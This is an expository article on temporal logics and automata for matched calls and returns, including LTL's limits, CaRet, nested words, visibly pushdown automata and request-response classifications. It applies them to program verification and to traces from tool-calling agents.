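# Temporal logics of matched calls and returns, for recursive programs and tool-calling agents

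## Traces with nested calls, and why finite memory cannot check them

Temporal logics of calls and returns are formal languages for stating requirements on computations in which one task starts another and waits for it to finish, as when one procedure in a program calls another. Many natural requirements relate the start of a task to its own end. For example, a procedure that takes a lock must release it before returning. The most widely used temporal logic handles the order of events well, but it cannot match each return to its call when calls can nest without limit.

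### Traces and linear temporal logic

A trace records one execution as a sequence of events, in the order they happened. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is used to state properties of such sequences. Its use for programs goes back to Pnueli (1977), who built on the notions of invariance, where a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation follows another at some later time.

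LTL formulas combine basic statements about a single event ("this event is a write") with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that look along the trace. "Next φ" holds at an event if φ holds at the following one. "φ until ψ" holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j, at i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j. Two useful abbreviations come out of "until": "eventually φ" (◇φ) means "true until φ", and "always φ" (□φ) means that "not φ" never turns up. The requirement that a read follows every write, which Alur, in *Model Checking*, uses as his plain example, becomes

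□(write → ◇read).

The trace "write, write, read" satisfies the formula, since the one read comes after both writes. The trace "write, read, write" does not.

Pucella points out in *The Finite and the Infinite in Temporal Logic* that most work interprets these operators over infinite sequences, because it deals with systems that never stop. De Giacomo and Vardi describe the small adjustments needed for finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. "Eventually" means "by the last event", and "next φ" is false at the last event, whatever φ is.

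### Calls, returns and the links between them

Events come in three kinds. A call starts an invocation, which is one execution of a procedure, a tool or a subagent. A return ends an invocation. An internal event does neither. Trace T, the running example, has eight events, and the lines on the right join each call to the return that ends the same invocation:

```
1  call build       ───────────┐
2    lock                      │
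3    call test      ───────┐   │
4      call fetch   ───┐   │   │
5      return fetch ───┘   │   │
6      unlock              │   │
7    return test    ───────┘   │
8  return build     ───────────┘
```

A build job starts (1), takes a lock (2) and starts a test (3). The test starts a fetch (4), the fetch finishes (5), and the test releases the lock (6). Then the test finishes (7), followed by the build (8). The matched call-return pairs are (1,8), (3,7) and (4,5). Events 2 and 6 are internal and belong to different invocations, since build takes the lock and test releases it.

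We can find these pairs by reading the trace from left to right and keeping a list of open calls. Each new call goes at the end of the list. Each return closes the most recent call still open and removes it from the list. Brackets in arithmetic pair up in the same way.

Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, give the definition without any procedure. A matching is a relation μ between positions of the trace that meets three conditions:

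1. If μ(i, j) holds, then i is a call, j is a return, and i comes before j.
2. No call has two returns, and no return has two calls.
3. If i is a call, j is a return and i ≤ j, then some position k with i ≤ k ≤ j satisfies μ(i, k) or μ(k, j).

Condition 3 is the main constraint. It prevents a call and a later return from both being unmatched, since at least one of them must have its partner in the stretch from the call to the return. It also forbids crossing links. Suppose we pair event 3 of trace T with event 5, and event 4 with event 7. Call 4 then has its partner after event 5, and return 5 has its partner before event 4, so neither partner lies in the stretch from 4 to 5, and the condition fails. When i = j, the condition rules out an event that is both a call and a return.

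When μ(i, j) holds, j is the matching return of i. A call without a matching return is a pending call, and a return without a matching call is a pending return. Alur and colleagues draw an example with calls at positions 2, 5 and 7 and returns at positions 1, 3 and 4. Only 2 and 3 match, so 1 and 4 are pending returns and 5 and 7 are pending calls. The pending returns all come before the pending calls, as condition 3 requires.

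A nested word is the sequence of events together with these links. It may be finite or infinite, and it is well-matched if nothing in it is pending. Trace T is well-matched, but its first four events alone are not, because build, test and fetch are all still open at that point. The call stack would then hold exactly these three calls. Any trace that stops in the middle of a task has pending calls, and a computation that runs forever may contain a call that never returns.

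A log does not have to store the links if every event is marked as a call, a return or internal, because the marks determine the links. Alur notes that marked sequences and nested words correspond one to one.

Trace V, the faulty companion of T, has three events: 1 call build, 2 call test, 3 return build. The build job returns although its test never did. Conditions 1 to 3 do not depend on names. Call 2 and return 3 are adjacent, so condition 3 requires a link between them, and the matching of V is the single pair (2,3). This means "return build" closes "call test", and "call build" is left pending. The fault appears both as a linked pair whose names differ and as a pending call.

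### What a machine with finitely many states can check

A property of traces is regular if a machine with finitely many states can check it. The machine reads the events one at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the event it has just read. Its current state is its only memory, and its state after the last event determines whether it accepts the trace. Two states are enough to check that a read follows every write. The machine is in the second state when a write has not yet been followed by a read, and in the first state otherwise. A write moves it to the second state, a read moves it back to the first, and it accepts the trace if it ends in the first.

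Every LTL property is regular, but some regular properties cannot be expressed in LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has an even number of events", which a two-state machine can check but no LTL formula on finite traces can express. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2025) restates an old result that gives the exact boundary. On finite traces, LTL can express the same properties as monadic first-order logic, whose formulas refer to single positions and their order ("for every position x there is a later position y such that ..."). Monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of positions, is stronger and expresses exactly the regular properties. What follows uses only the fact that LTL cannot express a property that no finite-state machine can check.

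No finite-state machine can check that every call has a matching return when nesting depth is unlimited. Suppose a machine with k states could. There are k + 1 possible runs on 0 to k calls but only k states, so by the pigeonhole principle two of these runs, one with n calls and one with a larger number m, end in the same state. If n returns follow in both runs, the machine must accept the first trace, where every call is matched, and reject the second, where m − n calls are still pending. But it reads the same returns from the same state, so it gives the same answer for both. This contradiction arises for every k, so no LTL formula can express the property.

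The same limit holds for infinite traces. Let internal events continue forever after the last return, and pick one accepting run for each number of calls from 0 to k. Two of these runs, with m and n calls where m > n, again share a state after their calls. Following the first run up to that state and the second run from there gives an accepting run on a trace with m − n pending calls.

It helps to see what LTL does when someone tries anyway. The obvious attempt is □(call → ◇return), "a return eventually follows every call". Trace V satisfies it. Both of its calls have a return somewhere after them, and the formula has no means of noticing that it is the same return. Adding names repairs this case: □(call test → ◇return test) is false on V. It fails again as soon as an invocation of test can start another test, because "call test, call test, return test" satisfies the formula with the outer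 call still open. (With a fixed limit on how deep calls may nest, a finite machine can simply count up to the limit, and the obstacle disappears in principle.)

Besides counting open calls, a checker must often remember something about each one. An example is the requirement "if p holds when a procedure starts, q holds when it returns". If k calls are nested and p can be true or false at the start of each, the trace can begin in 2^k ways. Any two of these beginnings differ at some call. Both can be continued in the same way, with q failing only at the return of that call, and then only the trace where p was true at the start of the call violates the requirement. A machine that judges both traces correctly must be in different states after the two beginnings, so it needs at least 2^k states for nesting of depth k. This bound holds even if every call returns properly.

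### Where the problem came from

That last requirement is among the oldest in program verification. A pre-condition must hold when a procedure starts, and the procedure then guarantees a post-condition when it returns. Pucella traces frameworks for checking these conditions back to work by Hoare in 1969. He describes the same difficulty as the proof above, that identifying the event at which a procedure returns requires matching the calls and returns made inside its body. Partial correctness requires the post-condition only if the procedure returns, while total correctness also requires that it does return, which in nested-word terms means that the call does not stay pending.

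A second family of requirements concerns the call stack. A security requirement may let a program invoke module A only while module B is on the stack, or let a critical procedure run only if every procedure on the stack holds the necessary privilege. Other requirements guard against running out of memory. In embedded software, where the stack is small, an interrupt can arrive while the system is still handling an earlier one, so engineers may want a guarantee that the stack never holds more than ten interrupt handlers. Whether a machine with finite memory can check a requirement in this family depends on the requirement. Such a machine can count up to ten handlers if it can tell when each one finishes, but it cannot tell this if calls can nest without limit between a handler's start and finish.

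Both families became pressing when model checking, the automatic comparison of a system's possible executions with a specification, reached ordinary software. Alur describes how tools such as SLAM and BLAST translate a C program into a simplified model that keeps the program's call stack but reduces its data to a finite set of true-or-false facts. Algorithms already existed for checking LTL against these models, but LTL could not refer to the stack. Researchers had found procedures for particular stack properties, but no general language covered both these and pre- and post-conditions.

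In 2004, Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan treated the two families together in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*. Their logic, CaRet, marks each event as a call, a return or internal, and extends LTL with operators that follow the links between calls and returns. Checking one stack-using description against another is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance, but the marks avoid this problem by making the program and the specification push and pop at the same moments. Automata with a stack make this precise. According to *Nested Words*, a University of Pennsylvania web page that Alur maintains, the stack automata also date from 2004, the formulation with explicit links dates from 2006, and the same structure fits HTML and XML documents, where a start tag acts as the call and an end tag as the return.

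Agents built on language models produce traces with a similar structure. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, starts a tool or a subagent and later receives its result. Before a subagent returns, it can start tools and subagents of its own. The 2004 definition already allows for this, since Alur and colleagues include remotely invoked components of a distributed system among the modules that a call may start.

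## What "every subtask is closed before its parent returns" can mean

Checking that "every subtask is closed before its parent returns" requires first deciding what a subtask is. If an agent hands a subtask to a subagent, the subtask is an invocation, with a call and a return in the trace. If the agent instead puts an item on a task list and ticks it off later, the trace contains an opening and a closing, both internal events, like the lock and unlock in trace T. A task list also requires deciding who may close an item and whether one closing can serve for several openings.

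### Four readings

Matched closing treats each subtask as a call that must end with a return of the same name before its parent returns. Trace T satisfies this reading because fetch returns before test, and test returns before build. Trace V fails it because build returns but test never does.

The other readings concern things that an invocation opens with an internal event. A lock is the usual example, but an open file or an item on a task list works the same way.

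Local closing requires the invocation that opened something to close it itself. Trace T fails this because build takes the lock at event 2, but test performs the only unlock, at event 6. Closing in scope also lets anything that invocation called, directly or indirectly, do the closing, as long as this happens before the invocation returns. Trace T satisfies this because test runs inside build and unlocks at event 6, before build returns at event 8. Every trace that satisfies local closing also satisfies closing in scope, but T shows that the converse is false.

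Which of the two is right depends on the purpose. Local closing suits a team that wants to check each procedure without looking inside the procedures it calls. But it rejects a build that ends by calling a cleanup procedure to release everything, even though nothing leaks. In their 2008 work on logics for nested words, Alur and colleagues distinguish the same two requirements and a weaker one, that every lock has an unlock somewhere after it in the trace. The trace "call build, lock, return build, unlock" meets the weaker requirement even though build returns while still holding the lock.

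One-to-one closing requires every opening to have its own closing. Suppose build performs "lock, lock, unlock" and then returns. The unlock comes after both locks, and build itself performs it before returning, so the trace satisfies local closing and closing in scope. It fails one-to-one closing because the two locks share one unlock. This is a fault for a reentrant lock, which its holder may take several times and must release the same number of times. It would be harmless if the closing operation closed everything that was open.

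One-to-one closing does not involve the parent, so a trace can satisfy it and still leave something open when an invocation returns. The table compares the readings on five traces. A dash means the reading does not apply because the trace has no lock.

| Trace | Matched closing | Local closing | Closing in scope | One-to-one closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| V | fails | – | – | – |
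| call build, lock, unlock, return build | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| call build, lock, lock, unlock, return build | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| call build, lock, return build, unlock | holds | fails | fails | holds |

### Returns without names

Matched closing requires a return with the subtask's own name. Without that condition, no trace could violate the requirement, whatever the system did. This follows from the definition of a matching. Suppose that call i has the matching return j, and that another call k lies between them. By condition 3 of the definition, either k has its return in the stretch from k to j, or j has its call there. The call of j is i, which comes before k, so k must have its return in that stretch. That return comes before j, because j is already matched with i. So in every nested word, each call inside a completed invocation has a matching return before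 that invocation ends.

Without the name on its return, trace V becomes "call build, call test, return". The return came from build, but the matching assigns it to test. A correct system would produce the same trace up to a point where test had finished and build was still running. The only sign of the fault is that "call build" is pending.

One can also require that every call have a matching return, an example Alur and colleagues gave when they introduced CaRet. This helps only once the run is over, since a pending call is normal while a task is still running. The check can also point to the wrong task. Suppose a deploy job started the build, and the trace is "call deploy, call build, call test, return, return". Build and deploy both returned, but test did not. The matching assigns the first return to test and the second to build, which leaves "call deploy" pending, so an engineer would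 start by looking in the deploy job, which ended properly.

Naming the returns solves this problem. In trace V as it stands, comparing the names in the one matched pair reveals the fault at event 3, without waiting for the run to end.

CaRet matches calls and returns by position alone, so the label on a return may differ from the label on its call. This was harmless in CaRet's original setting, where Alur and colleagues check recursive state machines, finite models of programs whose modules can call one another. A return in such a model always goes back to the most recent open call, so the model cannot produce trace V. A log that a harness assembles from separately running subagents may lack this guarantee.

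### Names of types and identifiers of single tasks

Comparing the names in matched calls and returns can reveal that a parent returned before its subtask only if the two tasks have different names. Suppose that test 1, an invocation of test, starts a second invocation, test 2. In the trace "call test 1, call test 2, return test 1, return test 2", the parent returns before its subtask. If the log records only the type of each task, the trace becomes "call test, call test, return test, return test", and the names agree in both matched pairs. With the numbers, the third event is visibly wrong because it ends test 1 while test 2 is the most recent open call.

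Unique identifiers expose the fault, but they do not fit the formal definitions directly. Alur and Madhusudan (2005), in *Visibly Pushdown Languages*, define their stack automata over finite sets of calls, returns and internal events, whereas a system that keeps starting tasks needs new identifiers without end. An ordinary program can bridge the gap. It keeps a list of the identifiers of open calls, compares each return with the last one on the list, and marks the return "same task" or "different task" before the automaton reads it. Two marks fit easily into a finite set. (When subagents run in parallel, returns can arrive in a different order without any fault, which needs separate treatment.)

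Locks raise the same problem. In "lock a, lock b, unlock a, unlock a", nothing releases b, but if the log omits the lock names, the trace looks balanced. Existing tools for Java solve this outside the formal language. JavaMOP, which Meredith, Jin and colleagues describe in *Efficient Monitoring of Parametric Context-Free Patterns*, generates monitors from written rules and runs a separate monitor for each lock object, so the rules don't need to specify which lock they apply to.

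In *Verifying Correct Usage of Context-Free API Protocols* (2019), Ferles, Stephens and Dillig analyse programs before they run, when the number of locks may have no limit. They add to the program a variable that holds one arbitrarily chosen lock, and count only the lock and unlock operations on it. Because the choice was arbitrary, a proof for this lock covers all of them.

### Which events count as calls

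One-to-one closing requires counting, and a machine with finitely many states cannot count arbitrarily many open locks or open calls. A visibly pushdown automaton (VPA) adds a stack to such a machine. It pushes on every call, pops on every return, and leaves the stack unchanged on internal events. It can therefore count locks only if the trace marks lock as a call and unlock as a return. If both are internal events, the stack does not change during "lock, lock, lock, unlock, unlock, unlock", and the automaton has only its finitely many states to count with.

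Alur and Madhusudan illustrate this with two symbols, a and b. If a is a call and b is a return, a VPA can check that a trace consists of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. It cannot check for b's followed by equally many a's under the same declaration, because it would have to pop before it had pushed anything. No declaration lets a VPA check that a trace has equally many a's and b's when they can appear in any order.

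It seems natural, then, to declare lock a call and unlock a return. But the locks then take part in the same matching as the tasks, and trace T comes out like this:

```
1  call build           ───────────────┐
2    lock               ───────────┐   │
3      call test        ───────┐   │   │
4        call fetch     ───┐   │   │   │
5        return fetch   ───┘   │   │   │
6      unlock           ───────┘   │   │
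7    return test        ───────────┘   │
8  return build         ───────────────┘
```

The unlock now closes "call test", and "return test" closes the lock. Two of the four pairs therefore have mismatched names, although T satisfies matched closing, closing in scope and one-to-one closing under the original declaration. The new declaration also requires that locks and invocations never cross.

Some engineers want exactly this requirement. Meredith and colleagues use the policy that releases must match acquires within each method call. Their rules treat a method's beginning and end as one pair of brackets and a lock's acquire and release as another, and require both kinds to nest properly together. They tested their monitor on a hand-written program with two faults. A nested method acquired the lock and ended without releasing it, and its caller then released the lock twice after acquiring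 it once. The monitor caught both faults, even though they cancel out in a count of acquires and releases over the whole trace.

The policy is too strict for other programs. Ferles and colleagues give the example of a recursive procedure, foo, that takes and releases its lock through two helper procedures, acquire and release. At the innermost level that uses the lock, leaving out a recursive call that does nothing, the trace is "call foo, call acquire, lock, return acquire, call release, unlock, return release, return foo". The program uses the lock correctly, but acquire returns while the lock is still held, so the trace fails local closing, closing in scope and the policy that Meredith and colleagues use. The trace does satisfy one-to-one closing, which is what a reentrant lock requires.

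If we only need to check a finished trace, we can avoid the conflict by using two automata, each with one stack. One reads task events as calls and returns and lock events as internal, while the other reads lock events as calls and returns and task events as internal.

Proving one-to-one closing for every run of a recursive program is harder, because the program's stack changes at calls and returns while the count of open locks changes at other times. Ferles and colleagues say this is why visibly pushdown automata do not solve their problem. They describe the program and the locking rules with two context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can generate nested structures, and check whether the locking grammar allows everything the program grammar can produce. No algorithm decides this for all grammars, but existing tools solve many practical cases. They tested their tool,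 CFPChecker, on 10 Java applications that used interfaces with rules of this kind. It verified the applications that followed the rules and produced counterexamples for those that did not.

### Six kinds of request and response

Whether one closing can serve several openings is a question that also comes up for requests and responses. In 2025 a group of researchers examined the familiar requirement that a response follows every request, and they found six different requirements behind the one phrase. Three questions tell them apart. Can a new request arrive while an earlier one is waiting? Can one response answer several requests? Can a response come that no request asked for? If no request can arrive while another is waiting, the question about shared responses does not arise, which leaves six combinations. The researchers label them RR1 to RR6, and three short traces are enough to separate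 them all:

| Type | New request while one waits | Shared response | Unrequested response | req, req, resp | req, resp, resp | req, req, resp, resp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR1 | yes | yes | yes | holds | holds | holds |
| RR2 | yes | yes | no | holds | fails | fails |
| RR3 | yes | no | yes | fails | holds | holds |
| RR4 | yes | no | no | fails | fails | holds |
| RR5 | no | – | yes | fails | holds | fails |
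| RR6 | no | – | no | fails | fails | fails |

RR3 fits a message broker that must pass on every message it receives and may send some more than once. RR4 fits a vending machine that takes one coin for each item and dispenses nothing for free, but may let coins accumulate first. RR6 fits a light switch, where on and off strictly alternate.

RR3 and RR4 are therefore two versions of one-to-one closing, and only RR4 forbids extra closings. A reentrant lock needs RR4 if releasing it more times than it was acquired is an error.

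RR3 and RR4 are not regular, because a checker has to count the waiting requests, and their number has no limit. The other four types are regular and can be written in LTL.

RR3 and RR4 use a variant of CaRet on finite traces of requests and responses, where each request is a call and each response is a return. RR3 states that every request has a matching return, and RR4 adds that every response has a matching call. The variant changes only the definition of the operator that leads from an event to its caller. At a return, CaRet's original operator skips the call that has just ended and leads to the enclosing call. The variant's operator leads to the return's own call, so a formula evaluated at a response can refer to its request.

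These traces contain only requests and responses, so they have no parent that could return too early. The classification specifies how many closings an opening needs, but not which invocation may perform them or when they must happen.

The researchers support their six types with arguments and worked examples but report no experiment on a running system. They tried three parser tools on grammars for RR3 and RR4. Menhir and Antlr worked well with both, while Pyparsing did not, apparently because it does not look ahead in the input. They found no monitor for CaRet that was still available.

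## Visibly pushdown automata

A machine that checks matched closing has to store the names of all open calls, and a visibly pushdown automaton (VPA) can keep them on its stack. A VPA is a pushdown automaton (a finite-state machine with a stack) in which the event alone determines whether the machine pushes, pops, or leaves the stack unchanged. Because of this restriction, VPAs can be combined and compared in ways that do not work for pushdown automata in general.

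### The definition

We first declare which events are calls, which are returns and which are internal, with finitely many of each. A VPA, as Alur and Madhusudan define it, then has

- a finite set of states, some of them initial and some of them final;
- a finite set of stack symbols, including a symbol ⊥ that marks the bottom of the stack;
- call transitions (q, a, q′, γ): in state q, on call a, go to state q′ and push γ, which can be any symbol except ⊥;
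- return transitions (q, a, γ, q′): in state q, on return a with γ on top of the stack, pop γ and go to q′;
- internal transitions (q, a, q′): in state q, on internal event a, go to q′.

A run starts in an initial state with only ⊥ on the stack and takes one transition for each event. If a return arrives when only ⊥ is left, the automaton reads ⊥ but does not remove it, so it can continue past a pending return. A run accepts if it ends in a final state, whatever is on the stack. Requiring an empty stack would rule out every trace with a pending call. The VPA accepts a trace if some run on it accepts, and a set of traces is a visibly pushdown language (VPL) if some VPA accepts exactly the traces in it.

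A VPA is deterministic if it has one initial state and never more than one applicable transition. A nondeterministic VPA can have many runs on the same trace, but the stack height after any event is the same in all of them, because it equals the number of calls still open. In an ordinary pushdown automaton, the stack height can differ between runs, since the automaton could push on "lock" in one state and pop on "lock" in another.

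### Automata for matched and local closing

Matched closing needs only one state, which is both initial and final, and two rules:

- on "call x", push x;
- on "return x", pop the top symbol, and continue only if it is x.

Internal events change nothing. If the names differ, no transition applies, so the run breaks off and the automaton rejects. Here are its stacks on traces T and V, with the top of the stack on the right:

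| Trace | Event | Stack after the event |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 call build | ⊥ build |
| T | 2 lock | ⊥ build |
| T | 3 call test | ⊥ build test |
| T | 4 call fetch | ⊥ build test fetch |
| T | 5 return fetch | ⊥ build test |
| T | 6 unlock | ⊥ build test |
| T | 7 return test | ⊥ build |
| T | 8 return build | ⊥ |
| V | 1 call build | ⊥ build |
| V | 2 call test | ⊥ build test |
| V | 3 return build | none: the top symbol is test, so the run breaks off |

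This automaton also accepts the first four events of T, because no error has occurred by then. To reject traces with pending calls, it must track whether the stack is empty, but it can read the top symbol only at a return. An example in *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* (Okhotin and Salomaa, 2014) suggests pushing a special symbol first. We use two states, idle and busy. A call in the idle state pushes its name with a star and moves to busy, and a return that pops a starred name moves back to idle. With idle as the only final state, the automaton accepts T and rejects its first four events.

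Stack symbols can also hold facts about the caller. To check local closing, let the state record one bit, which is 1 when the current invocation has a lock it has not released. A call pushes the caller's bit and sets the state to 0. A return is allowed only if the bit is 0, and it restores the caller's bit from the stack. In trace T, build's bit is 1 when it calls test. That bit is then on the stack, so the unlock inside test cannot change it. "Return test" restores the 1, so the run stops at "return build".

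To check closing in scope, the automaton needs three values instead of the bit: "none" if nothing is open, "own" if the current invocation has opened something, and "outer" if only its callers have. A lock sets the value to "own" and an unlock sets it to "none". A call pushes the current value and then changes "own" to "outer". At a return, "own" is an error, "none" stays "none" (an unlock in the called procedure counts for the caller too), and "outer" is replaced by the value on the stack. On T, the unlock at event 6 sets the value to "none", so neither remaining return is an error.

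### Why two VPAs can share a stack

Suppose we want to check matched closing and local closing together. On trace T, both automata push at events 1, 3 and 4 and pop at events 5, 7 and 8. A single stack can therefore serve both if each of its symbols is a pair. After event 4, the stack holds ⊥ (build, 0) (test, 1) (fetch, 0).

The general product construction works in the same way. Its states and stack symbols are pairs, with one member from each automaton, and it makes both automata's moves at once. The product accepts the intersection of the two languages if its final states are the pairs in which both members are final. It accepts the union if its final states are the pairs with at least one final member, provided that neither automaton ever gets stuck, which we can ensure by adding a dead state for failed runs. If the two automata have n₁ and n₂ states, the product has n₁·n₂ states, and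 Okhotin and Salomaa report examples where no deterministic VPA for the intersection can have fewer.

Ordinary pushdown automata have no such product, because one may need to push while the other pops. For example, one pushdown automaton can accept the traces with some a's, equally many b's and then any number of c's, by pushing on a and popping on b. Another can accept the traces with any number of a's, then some b's and equally many c's, by pushing on b and popping on c. The intersection contains the traces with equally many a's, b's and c's in that order, and no pushdown automaton accepts this language. The result for VPAs still holds, because b would have to be a return for the first automaton and a call for the second, and two VPAs can share a stack only if they use the same declaration. So an automaton that treats locks as calls and one that treats them as internal events cannot merge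 into one VPA.

To complement a deterministic VPA, we add a dead state so that it has exactly one run on every trace, then swap its final and non-final states. The new automaton accepts exactly the traces that the original rejects. Swapping fails for a nondeterministic VPA because a trace may have one run that ends in a final state and another that does not, in which case both automata accept it. We must therefore make a nondeterministic VPA deterministic before swapping its states.

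### Making a VPA deterministic

The standard method for automata without a stack is to keep the set of all states a run could have reached. An automaton with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. This is not enough for automata with a stack, because two runs in the same state can have different symbols on top of their stacks and so may move differently at a return.

The remedy is to keep pairs of states. A pair (p, q) means that some run was in state p just after the most recent call still open, and is in state q now. If no call is open, p is the state in which the run started. The deterministic automaton updates its set of pairs as follows:

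1. At an internal event, it replaces each pair (p, q) with the pairs (p, q′) for every transition from q to q′.
2. At a call, it pushes the whole current set together with the call itself. It then starts a new set, with a pair (p′, p′) for every state p′ that some run can enter at this call.
3. At a return, it pops the old set and the call. For each old pair (p, q), it looks for a call transition from q to some p′ that pushes some γ, a pair (p′, q′) in the current set, and a return transition from q′ to some q″ that pops the same γ. Whenever it finds all of these, it puts (p, q″) in the next set.

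A pending return works like an internal event, except that the transition must read ⊥. The automaton accepts if the second member of some pair in its last set is a final state. It never stores the original stack symbols, because step 3 looks them up in the transition table.

A small nondeterministic VPA shows the method at work. It accepts a trace if some return bears a different name from its call, and it has three states: S (searching), I (inside) and F (found). In S, every call gives it two options. It can push a blank and stay in S, or it can single out this call, push its name and move to I. In I, it pushes blanks at calls and pops them at returns until the name comes to the top. If the return that pops the name bears a different one, the automaton moves to F and stays there. On trace V, the sets of pairs develop like this:

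| Event | Pairs afterwards | Stack operation |
|---|---|---|
| start | (S, S) | |
| 1 call build | (S, S), (I, I) | push "call build" with the set {(S, S)} |
| 2 call test | (S, S), (I, I) | push "call test" with the set {(S, S), (I, I)} |
| 3 return build | (S, S), (S, F), (I, I) | pop "call test" and its set |

The pair (S, F) comes from the run that singled out "call test". That run had "test" on top of its stack when "return build" arrived, so it moved to F. Another run had singled out "call build" and then pushed a blank at event 2, so it is still in I. Both runs were in state I before event 3, and a plain set of states would have listed I only once. Step 3 recovers the symbol on top of each run's stack from the old pairs.

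An automaton with n states has n² pairs of states, so there are at most 2^(n²) sets of pairs. The deterministic VPA therefore has at most 2^O(n²) states. Each stack symbol also contains the call, so the number of stack symbols is at most 2^(n²) times the number of different calls.

Some languages require this growth. Okhotin and Salomaa present a family of languages, due to Alur and Madhusudan, in which each trace consists of an opening bracket, a list of pairs of numbers below n, a number v, a closing bracket and a number u. The trace is correct if the pair (u, v) is on the list. A nondeterministic VPA with 8n + 1 states can guess u and push it when the bracket opens. It then finds a pair on the list that begins with u, keeps the second number to compare with v, and pops u when the bracket closes to compare it with the last number. A deterministic VPA must record the whole set of listed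 pairs by the end of the list, because whether the trace is correct may depend on any of them. It cannot store the set on the stack, because its last push came before the list began. There are 2^(n²) possible sets, so it needs at least that many states. The growth is only polynomial if the nondeterministic automaton has at most a fixed number of runs on each trace.

### What VPAs cannot accept

An ordinary pushdown automaton can check that a trace has as many a's as b's, in any order, but no VPA can, whatever the declaration. The ordinary automaton keeps the surplus on its stack, so when it reads an a, it pushes if the a's are ahead and pops if the b's are ahead.

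Suppose a VPA accepted this language. We can assume it is deterministic. If a is a call and b is a return, consider traces that begin with b's. The stack starts empty, so the b's pop nothing and only the state can depend on how many there were. By the pigeonhole principle, two different numbers of b's, n and m, lead to the same state. If n a's follow in each case, the automaton accepts both traces or rejects both, although only the trace with n b's is balanced. If a is a return and b is a call, the same argument applies with the letters exchanged. Under every other declaration, the trace lacks either calls or returns, so the automaton never pops anything it has pushed and can do no more than a finite automaton.

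Alur and Madhusudan show that the restriction is mild in another sense. If a pushdown automaton pushes or pops at most one symbol per event, and each event is marked with what the automaton does to its stack there, the marked traces form a VPL. Erasing the marks gives back the original language. So VPAs can handle any nesting that a pushdown automaton can, as long as the trace shows where the nesting begins and ends. Every regular language is also a VPL under every declaration, since a VPA can ignore its stack.

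### Decision problems

Three questions come up repeatedly. Emptiness asks whether an automaton accepts no trace at all, universality whether it accepts every trace, and inclusion whether a second automaton accepts everything that the first accepts. The table combines results from Alur and Madhusudan with those that Okhotin and Salomaa collect, and covers nondeterministic automata on finite traces:

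| | Finite automata | VPAs | General pushdown automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed under union | yes | yes | yes |
| Closed under intersection | yes | yes | no |
| Closed under complement | yes | yes | no |
| Emptiness | NL-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Universality | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Inclusion | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, PSPACE those it can solve using polynomial memory, and EXPTIME those it can solve in time 2 to the power of a polynomial. NL, a class inside P, contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve using logarithmic memory. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

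Emptiness is easy to check. An algorithm collects all pairs of states (p, q) such that some well-matched trace leads from p to q. It starts with the pairs (p, p) and adds a pair for every internal transition. It then combines (p, q) and (q, r) into (p, r). If it has (p, q), and a call from p′ to p pushes the same symbol that a return from q to q′ pops, it adds (p′, q′). An automaton with n states has at most n² pairs, so the algorithm stops after at most n² additions. It then checks whether these pairs, together with pending returns and pending calls, connect an initial state to a final one. Alur and Madhusudan give a total time of O(n³).

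To test inclusion, we complement the second automaton, intersect the result with the first and test for emptiness. The exponential running time comes from making the second automaton deterministic. If it is already deterministic, like the automata for matched and local closing above, inclusion takes polynomial time. When the first automaton models a program and the second is a specification, the running time therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

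Deciding universality, whether a nondeterministic VPA accepts every trace, takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses alternating Turing machines with polynomial memory, whose computations branch into trees. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is EXPTIME-complete. A trace can record the whole tree by writing each configuration once forwards, as calls, and once backwards, as returns. A VPA of polynomial size can accept every trace that is not a correct record of an accepting computation, because it needs to find only one error and can use its stack to compare a configuration with the reversed copy. This VPA accepts all traces exactly when the machine rejects its input, so a fast test for universality would also quickly decide whether the machine accepts.

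### Input-driven languages and logic

Mehlhorn introduced VPAs in 1980 as input-driven pushdown automata, a term Okhotin and Salomaa still prefer. Mehlhorn was interested in memory use, and showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise any input-driven language on inputs of length n with memory of order (log n)²/log log n. Von Braunmühl and Verbeek reduced this to log n and also found the determinization by pairs of states. Algorithms with so little memory move back and forth over the input, so they do not suit a checker that sees each event once. McNaughton's parenthesis languages of 1967 are a narrower ancestor. They have no unmatched brackets, so they cannot describe a call that never returns.

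Alur and Madhusudan reintroduced the model in 2004 under its present name, with program verification in mind. They established the complexity of universality and inclusion, extended the theory to infinite traces and connected it to logic. They later reformulated it for nested words. *Adding Nesting Structure to Words* defines nested word automata, which have finitely many states and no stack. At a call, where a VPA would push a symbol onto its stack, a nested word automaton sends a state along the link to the matching return. At the return, it reads that state together with its current one.

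Monadic second-order logic expresses exactly the regular properties of finite traces. Alur and Madhusudan extend this result by showing that if formulas may also use the matching relation μ, they define exactly the VPLs. In this logic, the comparison of names in matched closing can be written as "for all x and y, if μ(x, y), then x and y have the same name".

The closure results let us translate formulas into automata step by step. A VPA can check μ(x, y) by pushing a mark at position x and looking for it when it pops at position y. "Or" corresponds to union and "not" to complement. For "there is a position x such that ...", we erase the marks for x and let the automaton choose the position nondeterministically. Conversely, a formula can describe an accepting run using sets of positions, one for each state and each stack symbol. The sets must fit the transitions, and the formula uses μ to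 require that a return pops what its call pushed. Because every property that CaRet can express is a VPL, the algorithms for VPAs can be used for CaRet and related logics.

### Infinite traces

A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states the run visits infinitely often. Under the Büchi condition, a run accepts if it visits some final state infinitely often. Under the Muller condition, the automaton has a list of sets of states, and a run accepts if the set of all states it visits infinitely often is on the list. Deterministic Muller automata without a stack accept exactly the same languages as nondeterministic Büchi automata without a stack, but deterministic Muller VPAs are strictly weaker than nondeterministic Büchi VPAs.

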